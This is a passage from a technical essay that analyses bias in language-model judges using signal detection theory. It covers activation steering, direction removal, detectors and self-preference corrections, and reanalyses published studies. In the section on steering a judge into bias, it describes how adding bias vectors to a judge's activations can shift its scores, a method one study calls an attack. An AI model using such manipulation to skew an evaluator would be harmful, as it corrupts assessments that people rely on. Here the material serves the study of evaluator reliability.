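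The strategy with the best agreement on MT-Bench thus left Claude with slightly stronger preferences for formatting and length than the plain prompt did. A developer who uses it to compare two models with different writing styles could get a less fair ranking than the plain prompt would give.

### Reanalysing the released verdicts

Soumik released the judges' individual verdicts, so one could resolve much of this uncertainty without rerunning the models. The simplest step is to count right, tied and wrong verdicts separately on LLMBar and on the 303 MT-Bench pairs with a human preference. These counts would give m and τ for each prompt and, for Claude, show which row of the earlier table is closest to the truth.

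A fuller analysis would fit one model to all the verdicts:

evidence for the first answer = d'·y + κ + b·x + noise.

Here y is +1 if the label favours the first answer, −1 if it favours the second and 0 for a human tie, and x is the difference in length or formatting. As in the earlier pairwise models, the noise has a standard deviation of √2 and τ sets the tie region. Fitting the model separately for each prompt would show whether a correction raised d' or only changed the tie region, the position lean or the cue weight. The model in *OSCAR* has similar terms for quality, position and length but scores a tie as half a win, so it would need an extra threshold for ties.

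For the swap and combined strategies, the analysis needs the verdict from each order, recorded before the rule turns contradictions into ties. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) give the same advice for perception experiments in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, arguing that pooling the two orders makes the data uninterpretable and that forcing undecided people to guess prevents researchers from separating perception from decision. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) applies this to judges by reporting order-sensitive pairs as a separate result.

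The LLMBar analysis should also treat natural and adversarial pairs separately. A rise in accuracy on the adversarial pairs alone could come from a lower cue weight, but a rise on both would be much harder to explain without an increase in d'. If Soumik's 200 pairs have the same mix as the full benchmark, only about 48 are natural. If a judge is right on 90% of those, its measured accuracy has a standard error of more than four percentage points. Running Claude with both prompts on all 100 natural pairs, in both orders, would take 400 calls.

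## What adding a vector to a judge's activations can change

Every correction so far has changed the text the judge reads or how many times it reads it. Activation steering instead changes the activations, the numbers the model computes from that text, which makes its effect easier to predict. If the judge turns its activations into a score in a simple enough way, adding the same vector on every input moves its threshold but cannot make it more discerning.

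### How to build a steering vector

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. The activation at the last token of a grading prompt has to contain whatever the model uses to produce its score, so researchers usually record and edit the numbers there.

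Both papers begin with contrast pairs, which are two versions of an input that differ only in the feature of interest. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave judges the same answer with and without a note that most reviewers had found it unhelpful. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who proved that comparisons alone cannot reveal a cue's effect.) *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studied social bias in question answering, using questions that the text doesn't settle. One version of each question ended with the stereotyped answer and the other with "not enough information".

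Researchers then subtract one activation from the other in each pair and average the differences to get the steering vector, v. Averaging keeps what the pairs have in common and cancels much of what is specific to each answer. This doesn't take many pairs. For Llama-2-13B, Li and colleagues found that ten pairs for each kind of social bias worked as well as a hundred. Using two versions of the same answer matters more. If researchers compared cited answers with different, uncited ones, and the cited ones happened to be better, the vector would represent quality as well as the presence of citations.

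Finally, the researchers choose a layer and a strength α, usually by trying several on a development set. While the judge runs, they replace the activation h at that layer with

h' = h + αv

and let the remaining layers run as usual. A positive α pushes the judge toward the feature and a negative one pushes it away.

### Why a constant vector cannot change the ranking

Suppose that the judge's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, which we can write as w·h. After steering, the score is

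w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v).

The last term is the same for every answer, so steering preserves the difference between any two answers' scores. The ROC curve and the AUC therefore don't change. A judge that accepted scores above t now behaves as if its threshold were t − α(w·v). If the scores of correct and wrong answers each have a standard deviation of σ, the criterion c changes by −α(w·v)/σ and d' stays the same.

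Two vectors with the same value of α(w·v) would produce identical verdicts, even if one was built from citations and the other from strict and lenient prompts.

In a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains both answers and the score is the judge's preference for the first. Adding a constant vector changes κ, the bias toward the first position. This could improve accuracy by cancelling an existing position bias, but it could not reduce a preference for answers with citations, because the vector shifts the score in the same direction whichever answer has them.

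For a biased judge that scores answers one at a time, we can return to the earlier example with a d' of 1.5 and a cue weight of 1, where half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones carry a citation. With the threshold at 1.25, these are the shares of answers that the judge accepts:

| Intervention | Correct, no citation | Correct, citation | Wrong, no citation | Wrong, citation | AUC |
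|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 89% | 11% | 40% | 0.83 |
| Subtract 1 from every score | 23% | 60% | 1% | 11% | 0.83 |
| Remove the citation's contribution | 60% | 60% | 11% | 11% | 0.86 |

Subtracting 1 from every score makes the judge accept fewer wrong answers with citations. But the judge also rejects most of the correct answers without citations, and a citation still raises an answer's score by one standard deviation.

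The last two rows are identical for answers with citations, just as a warning and a strict prompt had the same effect when every answer carried the cue.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) derived the same constant shift in a different form. They assume that a model represents a concept along a straight direction and that its log-odds for the concept are a weighted sum of the activation. Steering along that direction then adds the same constant to the log-odds on every input, as changing the model's prior belief would.

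Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on yes-or-no questions about personality, such as whether the model would agree with a ruthless statement. Their formula predicted the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B closely (correlation of 0.98 on held-out data), but only within a limited range of steering strengths. They fitted it to averages over many questions, and the average log-odds can rise in a straight line even if steering affects some questions much more than others. The close fit is therefore weaker evidence that steering preserves the order of individual items.

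### When the shift varies between answers

The derivation assumes that only a weighted sum lies between the edited activation and the score. When researchers steer a middle layer instead, the edit passes through later layers that are not linear, so the same vector can change one answer's score by two points and another's by none. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a finding by Tan and colleagues that a vector that works on some inputs may have no effect, or the opposite effect, on others. Uneven shifts can raise or lower the AUC, so adding a constant vector in a middle layer might improve a judge, though the derivation gives no reason to expect it.

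Even after the last layer, a score from 1 to 10 depends on several weighted sums, one for each possible score. Without random sampling, the model prints the score with the highest sum. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 2, and gives answer B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. It prints 8 for A and 7 for B. A vector that doubles the odds of a 2 and leaves the sums for the other scores unchanged would change A's score to 2 but not B's, reversing their order. A yes-or-no verdict depends only on the difference between two sums, so this reversal can't happen.

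The ends of the scale can also distort the measured AUC. If a vector pushes most scores down to the minimum, the AUC falls because too few useful thresholds remain, even though the model's evidence is as good as before.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, demonstrated this in small networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs. They trained each network to stop reconstructing one feature. The output for that feature fell almost entirely to zero, its minimum, and its AUC for detecting the feature was 0.505. Restoring only the constant added just before the output brought the AUC back to 0.815.

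In a version with a smooth output that did not cut off at zero, the suppressed signal became about 20 times smaller, but its AUC stayed at 0.85 whether or not the constant was restored. When Samanta and colleagues added another trainable nonlinear layer before the output, restoring the constant raised the AUC only to 0.54, compared with 0.79 before suppression. These networks are far simpler than a judge, but they show why an evaluator should measure AUC on the model's probabilities as well as on its printed scores, since a fall that appears only in the printed scores comes from the scale.

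### Removing a direction instead of adding one

To remove a cue, researchers can delete the part of the activation that lies along the cue's direction. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the edited activation is

h' = h − (h·u)u.

Removing the direction u from the activations changes the score by −(h·u)(w·u). Unlike the α(w·v) change from adding a vector, this amount depends on the answer, because h·u is larger for answers that carry the cue. Removal can therefore change the ranking, and in the citation example it raises the AUC from 0.83 to 0.86.

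That result requires a direction that contains only the cue. If the cue and quality directions overlap, with a cosine of ρ between them, deleting the cue direction also deletes part of the quality direction. Samanta and colleagues show that the squared length of what remains is 1 − ρ². In the extreme case, where they placed two features in opposite directions along one axis, removing one feature's direction more than doubled the error in reconstructing the other.

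We can work out the cost to a judge if its score reads the activation along the quality direction and the noise is equal in all directions. The cue then affects the score only because the two directions overlap, and removing it multiplies d' by √(1 − ρ²). These are the results if d' starts at 1.5 and the cue weight at 1:

| Overlap ρ | d' after removal | AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 0.84 |
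| 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Leaving the bias in place gives an AUC of 0.83, so removing it raises the AUC only if the overlap is below about 0.45. At an overlap of 0.8, the judge would no longer reward citations, but its AUC would be lower than before. Someone who measured only bias would conclude that the correction had completely succeeded.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) gives the example of a program that screens job applications. Gender and profession are correlated in real data, so deleting gender from the program's activations can damage its predictions of profession. The paper's method, SPLICE, deletes the unwanted direction but keeps the covariance between the activations and the label the program is supposed to predict.

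In the example above, SPLICE would keep the full distance between the average correct and wrong answers, but it would also enlarge the noise by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), so d' would fall by as much as under ordinary removal. Holsteg and colleagues prove a related result: a new linear classifier trained on the edited activations, without a penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions whichever projection was used to delete the direction. The choice of projection can still matter for a judge that isn't retrained, because its later layers still process activations as they did before the edit.

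### Steering a judge into and out of bias

Xu and colleagues (July 2026) applied steering to seven biases in judges. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, collected an answer to each from one of six models, and made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer for each bias. Most versions only added a note, for example that the answer was carefully revised or that its author was an extremist. Others changed the length or tone, or inserted citations. For each of six of the biases, people compared 250 pairs and rated the two versions almost exactly equal in quality.

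Seven judges then scored the answers from 1 to 10. Unfavourable versions lowered the average score by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B), while favourable ones had little effect. A strict instruction lowered GPT-4.1's average for unmodified answers from 8.5 to 5.3, but it still penalised unfavourable versions by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 without the instruction.

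The researchers mapped the activations of three open judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. They report detailed steering results only for Llama-3.1-8B. They built each vector only from pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points.

They added the vector while the judge scored clean answers, to see whether it would reproduce the bias without any change to the text. They call this an attack. They also tried random vectors of the same length and, for four of the biases, vectors taken from other biases. The table shows the resulting shift in the distribution of scores. When all scores move in one direction, the shift equals the change in the average score.

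| Cue behind the vector | Shift in points | Rank correlation with unsteered scores | Shift, other bias's vector | Shift, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers disliked it | 3.43 | 0.58 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Disreputable author | 2.65 | 0.64 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Claims lack citations | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Condensed wording | 1.46 | 0.70 | – | 0.19 |
| Unreviewed AI output | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
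| Carefully revised (raises scores) | 0.85 | 0.79 | – | 0.14 |

The random vectors had effects 6 to 11 times smaller, so not every disturbance of that size produces these shifts. But this control is easy to pass. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of only 1/64 with the direction that determines the score, so w·v is close to zero. Any vector that pointed toward low scores would shift them more than a random one, whether or not it had anything to do with bias.

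Swapping in a vector from another bias is a better test, and it produced about 40% to 45% of the original shift. Xu and colleagues conclude that each bias's direction is partly shared with the others and partly its own. The shared part may only be a push toward lower scores, which is how a change in criterion would look inside the model.

### Did the attack preserve the judge's ranking?

The rank correlations come closest to testing the constant-shift derivation. The clean scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Lowering every score by 1.13 points and rounding to whole scores should therefore leave a correlation above 0.95, as long as the scores stay equally spread out, but the correlation with the vector for unreviewed AI output was 0.80.

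Either steering changed the order of the answers, or it gave many of them the same few scores. A correlation as low as 0.58 would result without any reversals if about 87% of the answers received one low score and the best 13% a higher one. Counting the ties in the steered scores would show which happened.

The correlations also depend on how Xu and colleagues chose the strength of each vector. They looked for the largest shift at which at least 93% of the outputs were valid scores and the rank correlation was at least as high as under a comparable edit to the text. For the note about reviewers, that minimum correlation was only 0.51. A weaker vector for the same note shifted the scores by 1.33 points and kept a correlation of 0.71. The random vectors kept correlations of at least 0.95, but they hardly moved the scores, so these results don't show that random vectors preserve rankings better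 at an equal shift.

The floor also protects the judge's original ranking, which may be wrong. A correction that made the judge more discerning would have to change some of that ranking. Since the benchmarks have answer keys, one could mark each clean answer right or wrong and calculate the AUC with and without the vector. The judge would also need to see the question. Xu and colleagues describe a prompt that contains both question and answer, but their printed templates have a place only for the answer.

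### A defence tested only on biased inputs

As a defence, Xu and colleagues subtracted the vector while the judge scored unfavourable versions. For three biases, this removed 52% to 62% of the difference between the biased and original score distributions. Asking a language model to rewrite the answer in neutral terms removed only 9% to 15%. When they estimated the vectors on four-fifths of the examples and tested them on the rest, the reduction was still 45% to 54%, so overfitting explains little of the effect.

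But the cue had already lowered the score of every answer in this test by at least two points, so anything that raised scores would have helped. If the average drop was below about 3.2 points, adding two points to each printed score would have done at least as well as the best vector, without access to the model's activations. As in the citation example, adding a constant and truly removing the cue's effect give the same scores for answers that carry the cue.

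Xu and colleagues don't report how the defence affects clean answers, which would show whether it makes the judge more discerning or only moves its threshold. In the attack, adding a vector lowered clean scores by one to three points, so subtracting one could well raise them by a similar amount. The concern is realistic because in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), vectors against self-preference flipped 97% of biased votes but did not reliably preserve correct ones.

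One fixed vector also only roughly matches how the cues change the activations. Across five of the biases, the main direction accounted for 39% to 47% of the variation in how a cue displaced the activations, while five directions together accounted for 83% to 89%. Subtracting a single vector therefore corrects some answers too much and others too little. Xu and colleagues present steering as a probe of what causes the bias, not as a remedy, and their results support that use. Editing this part of the activation was enough to change scores in either direction, but this gives little evidence about whether a steered judge would be better at telling good answers from bad ones.

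### Steering only the inputs that need it

A developer could avoid shifting clean answers by steering only when a detector flags the input. With a perfect detector, subtracting 1 from the score of every answer with a citation removes the citation's contribution and raises the AUC in the example to 0.86. A real detector misses some of these answers and flags some clean ones, which creates new differences between answers of equal quality. If the detector is right 95% of the time for both kinds of answer, the judge gets about 80% of the possible gain in AUC. If the detector's accuracy is 80%, the judge gets less than a quarter of the gain, and at 74% accuracy it gets almost none.

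Xu and colleagues built two detectors from Llama-3.1-8B's activations. One detected whether an answer carried an unfavourable cue, with an AUC of 0.97. The other predicted whether the cue would lower the answer's score by at least one point, with an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks not used in its training. A language model given only the text had an AUC of 0.62. The 0.82 measures how well the detector finds answers that the judge will mark down unfairly, not how well the judge tells good answers from bad ones, which the study doesn't measure.

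If the detectors' scores follow the equal-variance model, a detector with an AUC of 0.97 can be right about 91% of the time for both groups, and one with an AUC of 0.82 about 74%. With the first, the judge in the example would get almost two-thirds of the possible gain. The second would help only if the push were weaker, although predicting harm is not quite the same task as recognising a cue.

FairSteer shows how much a detector can matter, though in question answering rather than judging. Li and colleagues tested it on BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social groups. Only some of the questions have a definite answer in the text. Llama-3-8B answered 71.0% correctly without steering, 62.2% with the vector added on every question, and 90.2% with it added only on questions the detector flagged.

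The drop to 62.2% is what one would expect from a shift in criterion. Li and colleagues built the vector entirely from questions without a definite answer, where "not enough information" is correct. On every other question that reply is wrong, so steering toward it pushes the model toward an error. Steering on every question did reduce the measured bias on the ambiguous questions from 13.6 to 0.7, much as the debiasing prompt did for GPT-4o.

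The rise to 90.2% is probably a gain in discernment on BBQ, but much of it may come from the detector rather than the vector. Li and colleagues trained the detector on BBQ examples labelled by whether the model had given the stereotyped answer or the correct one, so it had already learned to recognise the model's mistakes on this benchmark. To find out what the vector contributes, one could skip the steering, replace the model's answer with "not enough information" whenever the detector flags a question, and compare the results.

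Steering flagged inputs barely affected general ability. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 68.37% to 68.34%. But the detector was also trained on MMLU questions, all labelled as unbiased, and it may be less reliable on unfamiliar material. When Li and colleagues trained separate detectors on single kinds of social bias, each was right 85% to 94% of the time on its own kind but mostly below 80% on the others. A detector with accuracy below 80% would help the judge in the citation example very little.

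## Steering a judge away from its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over those of other models. It is harder to correct than a preference for citations, because the judge's own answer is sometimes better and a vote for it is then justified. A steering vector that stopped the judge from choosing its own answers would remove these justified votes along with the biased ones. *Breaking the Mirror*, from September 2025, counts both kinds of vote, so it gives an unusually direct measure of how many justified votes a steering vector removes.

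### Sorting the judge's votes

The judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared its own one-sentence summaries of 1,000 news articles from the XSUM dataset with GPT-3.5's and chose the better summary in each pair. A panel of Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the same pairs, and its majority vote served as the right answer. Llama and the panel saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs where the verdict changed with the order. One version of the prompt hid who had written the summaries, and the other labelled them as Llama's own response and another model's.

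| Panel's choice | Llama voted for itself | Llama voted for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's summary | Wrong self-preference | Right vote for GPT-3.5 |
| Llama's summary | Right self-preference | Not tested |

The researchers built steering vectors in two ways. One, the contrastive vector, is Llama's average activation when it gave an unbiased verdict minus its average activation when it gave a biased one. The two averages come from different articles rather than matched pairs, so if most unbiased verdicts were votes for GPT-3.5, the main difference between the averages is which model Llama voted for.

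The researchers trained the optimised vector at layer 14, using 20 steps of gradient descent to make votes for GPT-3.5 more likely and votes for Llama less likely. They trained it on the 20% of wrong self-preferences in which Llama favoured its own summary most strongly. GPT-3.5's summary was the right choice in all of these, so the training did not reward leaving right self-preferences unchanged.

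### How many votes each vector reversed

The table gives the share of votes in each group that changed, assuming the paper's caption is correct that all the entries are flip rates. An ideal correction would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the other two.

| Intervention | Wrong self-preferences | Right self-preferences | Right votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive vector, with labels | 97% | 93% | 20% |
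| Contrastive vector, no labels | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector, with labels | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimised vector, no labels | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |

The contrastive vectors reversed almost as many right self-preferences as wrong ones. Without labels, the optimised vector left about half of the right votes in each group unchanged. Memorisation of training items explains little of its 97% flip rate. If those items made up a fifth of the group and all of them flipped, 96% of the others must have flipped too.

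*Breaking the Mirror* also presents as a sign of success the average probability that Llama gave to its own summary. Without labels, the optimised vector moved this average from 0.52 to 0.50, closer to the 48% of pairs in which the panel preferred Llama's summary. But it also reversed at least 47% of the votes in every group, and the average hardly moved because these reversals largely cancelled out.

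### Hits and false alarms

In signal detection terms, we can count a vote for GPT-3.5 as a hit if the panel also preferred GPT-3.5's summary and as a false alarm if the panel preferred Llama's.

With the contrastive vector and labels, Llama voted for GPT-3.5 on 97% of the pairs where it had wrongly preferred its own answer and on 80% of the pairs where it had already chosen GPT-3.5 correctly. Its hit rate is therefore between 80% and 97%, depending on the sizes of the two groups. It also voted for GPT-3.5 on 93% of the pairs where it had rightly preferred its own answer, and these votes are false alarms.

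| Intervention | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive vector, with labels | 80–97% | 93% | −0.6 to 0.4 |
| Contrastive vector, no labels | 77–97% | 87% | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Optimised vector, no labels | 50–97% | 47% | 0.1 to 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 49–92% | 11% | 1.2 to 2.6 |

The judge with a contrastive vector could barely tell which summary the panel preferred. The range for the optimised vector is too wide to conclude much from.

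These bounds don't show how much sensitivity the vectors removed. The researchers sorted the pairs by Llama's earlier verdict, so the false-alarm rate in this sample was zero by construction before steering, and any disturbance could only raise it. The sample is missing the unsteered judge's false alarms, the pairs in which Llama wrongly chose GPT-3.5. Without those pairs, we can't calculate a baseline d' or count any false alarms that steering corrected.

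The paper's other figures allow a rough estimate of the group sizes. People checked the panel's verdicts and agreed with 43.8% of them among the wrong self-preferences, 84.7% among the right self-preferences, 90.5% among the right votes for GPT-3.5 and 80.2% overall. For the three rates to average 80.2%, wrong self-preferences must make up between 11% and 22% of the pairs that people checked. If we also treat Llama's average probability of 0.52 as its share of votes for itself, and assume that people checked the pairs judged without labels, then 100 pairs would divide roughly as follows:

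- 15 wrong self-preferences
- 37 right self-preferences
- 37 right votes for GPT-3.5
- 11 wrong votes for GPT-3.5, the missing group

On these numbers, the unsteered judge had a hit rate of 71% and a false-alarm rate of 23%, which gives a d' of 1.3 and a c of +0.1. The contrastive vector would lower d' to between −0.3 and 0.5, and the optimised vector to between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on what happened to the missing group. For every 100 pairs, each vector would correct about 15 wrong self-preferences, but the contrastive vector would spoil about 41 right votes and the optimised vector about 36. Even if steering also corrected all 11 votes in the missing group, both vectors would spoil more votes than they corrected.

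The estimate depends on several assumptions, and the counts for all four groups would make it unnecessary. But steering would have improved this judge only if the vectors were far less harmful than the published flip rates suggest, or if wrong self-preferences were far more common.

### Entries that don't fit the caption

The row for the warning prompt is hard to believe. The prompt told Llama that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs, but that it should still choose its own response if that was objectively better. If the published figures are flip rates, the prompt corrected none of Llama's wrong self-preferences, reversed every right one, and reversed 88% of its right votes for GPT-3.5. Nearly every vote in the sample would then have been wrong.

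The row makes sense if the last two entries are the shares of correct votes that Llama kept. The prompt would then have changed no votes for Llama and 12% of the correct votes for GPT-3.5, and so had almost no effect. The paper's text defines stability as the share of correct votes preserved, but the caption calls every entry a flip rate, so this row may contain the wrong measure.

The optimised vector with labels may have the same problem. If its figures are flip rates, they give a d' between −1.7 and −1.5, which would mean that the vector left most errors in place and turned most right votes into wrong ones. If they are preserved shares, the vector made a weak correction, fixing 23% of the errors and keeping about 80% of the right votes.

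The interpretation of the other rows is more certain. *Breaking the Mirror* explicitly reports high flip rates on correct self-preferences and low ones on correct votes for GPT-3.5 for the contrastive vectors. The entries for the optimised vector without labels are so close to 50% that either reading gives nearly the same bounds on d'. The fine-tuning row makes sense only as flip rates, because the other reading would mean that training on the panel's verdicts reversed about 90% of the votes that already agreed with them, which is unlikely.

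The table probably overstates fine-tuning's lead over the other interventions. The researchers trained Llama on all the examples from the three groups and describe no held-out set, so they seem to have tested it on the same examples. Fine-tuning was also the only intervention that used examples of right self-preference. Even with both advantages, it corrected only half of the cases of wrong self-preference.

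### When people sided with Llama

A more basic problem is that, in the human check, people agreed with the panel on only 43.8% of the self-preferences it had labeled wrong. If they had to pick one of the two summaries, they sided with Llama on the other 56.2%. In that case, a vector that reversed 97% of these votes would, by human standards, have made slightly more of them wrong than it corrected.

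Llama and the panel had voted the same way in the other two tested groups, so across all three groups the unsteered Llama agreed with people slightly more often than the panel did. This comparison is unfair to the panel because it leaves out the pairs where Llama chose GPT-3.5 and the panel disagreed. One would also expect two judges to differ, and human opinion to split, on close calls. Still, the result means that many of the wrong self-preferences may have been reasonable choices between two similar summaries.

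### A shifted criterion or several directions?

Because steering also damaged correct votes, the researchers infer that self-preference occupies several directions in the activations or is represented nonlinearly. In one of the paper's two workshop abstracts, they instead emphasize finding linear representations of self-preference. A simpler explanation is that the vector made Llama more likely to vote for GPT-3.5 regardless of which summary was better, as adding a constant to the judge's evidence would.

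For the judge in the estimate above, a pure threshold shift would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations to reverse 97% of the wrong self-preferences, and it would also reverse about 82% of the right ones. The contrastive vector without labels reversed 87% of the right ones. Since a pure threshold shift would reverse nearly as many, the damage to right self-preferences alone is little reason to suppose that there are several directions.

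However, the contrastive vectors also reversed 20% to 23% of Llama's correct votes for GPT-3.5, and the optimised vector reversed 50%. A pure shift toward GPT-3.5 would have reversed none of them. With the optimised vector, Llama also chose GPT-3.5 less often in pairs where it had originally preferred GPT-3.5 than in pairs where it had originally preferred its own answer. A constant shift cannot produce that result, because it would not change how the pairs rank by strength of preference for GPT-3.5.

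Several directions could explain these reversals, but so could a bias toward one position. In the version without labels, Llama answers "1" or "2", so the vector may have changed how much Llama favours one position rather than its preference between the two authors. If the steered judge always chose the same position, and each model's summary came first equally often, it would reverse half of the votes in every group. The optimised vector reversed close to half of both kinds of right vote, but not of the wrong self-preferences.

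The order of the summaries could also have inflated the apparent success. Llama's summary comes first in all three of the paper's printed examples. If the steering test used only that order, a push toward the second position would look the same as a reduction in self-preference. The researchers name order bias as a major confounding factor for the contrastive vectors, and they report no random-vector control.

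Results from an earlier stage of the project are only partly consistent with a threshold shift. In *Manipulating Self-Preference in LLMs*, Nguyen, Barzdukas and colleagues found that Llama chose its own summary over GPT-3.5's in 77.5% of the pairs where its verdict was confident and consistent. Adding their best vector reversed about 85% of the votes for GPT-3.5, but subtracting it reversed only about 26% of the votes for Llama. Some asymmetry is expected, because a judge that usually votes for itself has more votes far from the threshold on that side. But if its evidence were normally distributed, an equal shift in the other direction would have reversed about 52% of the votes for Llama. The vector was therefore about half as strong in the direction that corrects self-preference.

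### Claiming and disclaiming authorship

Experiments on self-recognition, where a model says whether it wrote a text, also show both kinds of effect. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) built a vector from texts that the model had correctly identified as its own or as human. Adding the vector at layers 14 to 16 made the model claim it wrote every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. This looks like an extreme shift in criterion. But because the hit and false-alarm rates were both 100% or both 0%, we can't tell from this test whether any sensitivity remained.

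*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports results at less extreme rates for Llama-3.1-70B. Without steering, the model gave an average probability of 0.85 to having written its own summaries and 0.16 to having written human ones. If we treat these probabilities as rates, d' is about 2.0. G. then steered the model along a direction related to how uncertain it is about the next word. Strong steering at every token raised both averages to 0.99 when applied one way and lowered both to 0.05 when applied the other way.

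When G. steered only the tokens before the summary, the average for human summaries rose to 0.71, while the average for the model's own summaries stayed roughly the same. If steering had only shifted the threshold by that much, the average for the model's own summaries would have risen above 0.99. Instead, d' fell to about 0.5, so the vector made the model less discerning as well as more likely to claim authorship.

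Steering only the summary's own tokens had a different effect again. In both directions, it made the model deny writing its own summaries, with the average falling to about 0.06, and never led it to claim human ones. G. concludes that self-recognition has several causes and depends on the surrounding context, which supports the idea that a single vector cannot fully capture it. But the experiment had only 20 summaries of each kind, and recognising a text is a different task from preferring it.

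*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) provides evidence from judges' preferences that self-preference has several causes. Replacing a few words with synonyms made judges less likely to favour their own answers, but the preference recovered when the researchers neutralised differences in style more completely. Mahbub and Feng suggest that a judge can recognise its own work at many levels of meaning. If so, a vector that removed only the self-preference due to style would leave the rest in place.

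### How much of the preference is for the self?

In January 2026, most of the same researchers questioned whether they had been steering self-preference at all. A judge that can't answer a question well may also be bad at judging answers to it, and will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by mistake. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. If the judge chose its own losing answer more often than the replacement, they counted only the difference as self-preference.

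On average, this control removed 89.6% of the measured bias. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Probability of choosing its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Instructions (AlpacaEval) | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 37.6% | 9.1 points |

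For XSUM, Roytburg and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both were about 20 points less likely to choose their own losing summaries than other models' losing summaries, so steering them away from their own summaries would have worsened this bias.

The estimate for Llama without labels supports the same conclusion. A judge with a d' of 1.3 and no preference for either author would make about 13 of the 15 wrong self-preferences in every 100 pairs, simply because it often misjudges which summary is better. Moving its threshold could correct those errors only by creating others. The control is imperfect because two losing answers may not be equally bad, but Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results when they matched the answers or the models more closely.

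When labels showed Llama which summary was its own, however, its average probability of choosing that summary rose from 0.52 to 0.72. If its sensitivity stayed the same, this corresponds to c rising from about 0.1 to 0.7. That is a large bias, and a threshold shift could usefully reverse it. An added instruction may have caused part of the rise, because the printed version of the prompt with labels also told Llama to consider its own writing preferences.

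*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of authorship labels. Ten models rated sets of story ingredients that they had selected from a fixed list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With labels, every judge rated sets marked as its own higher on average than sets marked as another model's, by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale. The gap was about the same whether the label was true or false.

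In that experiment, the label acts as a cue with a fairly constant weight. A vector might cancel it, but removing the label from the prompt is easier and doesn't affect how the judge reads the answers. Hiding the models' identities would not have helped in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers in which every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it. Revealing the identities reduced this effect by about 8%.

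A better test of a correction would measure the judge's bias and its discernment on different pairs. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, do this for 20 models. They measure self-preference on pairs of nearly equal quality and subtract a baseline taken from comparisons that don't include the judge's own answers. They measure discernment on pairs with a clear quality gap and exclude judges that choose the better answer less than 80% of the time. A vector that removed only self-preference would change Llama's results on the nearly equal pairs without changing its accuracy on the pairs with a clear gap. Based on the published flip rates, the contrastive vectors would probably lower that accuracy when the better answer was Llama's own.

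## Steering and readout experiments that separate sensitivity from criterion

The studies of steered judges so far reported reversed votes or shifts in average scores, so we had to reconstruct d' and c from partial data. Three studies from autumn 2026 measured both directly, but none concerns grading answers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* tests whether models act when they should, and *FearCaut-Qwen* steers a model that rates earthquake damage. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. An earlier method, JUSSA, uses a judge but steers a different model, which writes a more honest answer for the judge to use as a comparison.

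### Putting the threshold on a fixed scale

The criterion c depends on the items in the test, so it isn't comparable between tests. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* gets around this by calculating how much evidence each question contains. Every question in its benchmark, FLIPACT, describes an object that is too dry, too hot, too loose and so on, and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. The object's state is a whole number v, with 0 as normal. The tool changes the state by δμ, where δ is the direction (+1 or −1) and μ is the size of the change, from 1 to 3. The evidence score is how much closer to normal the object ends up:

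ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|.

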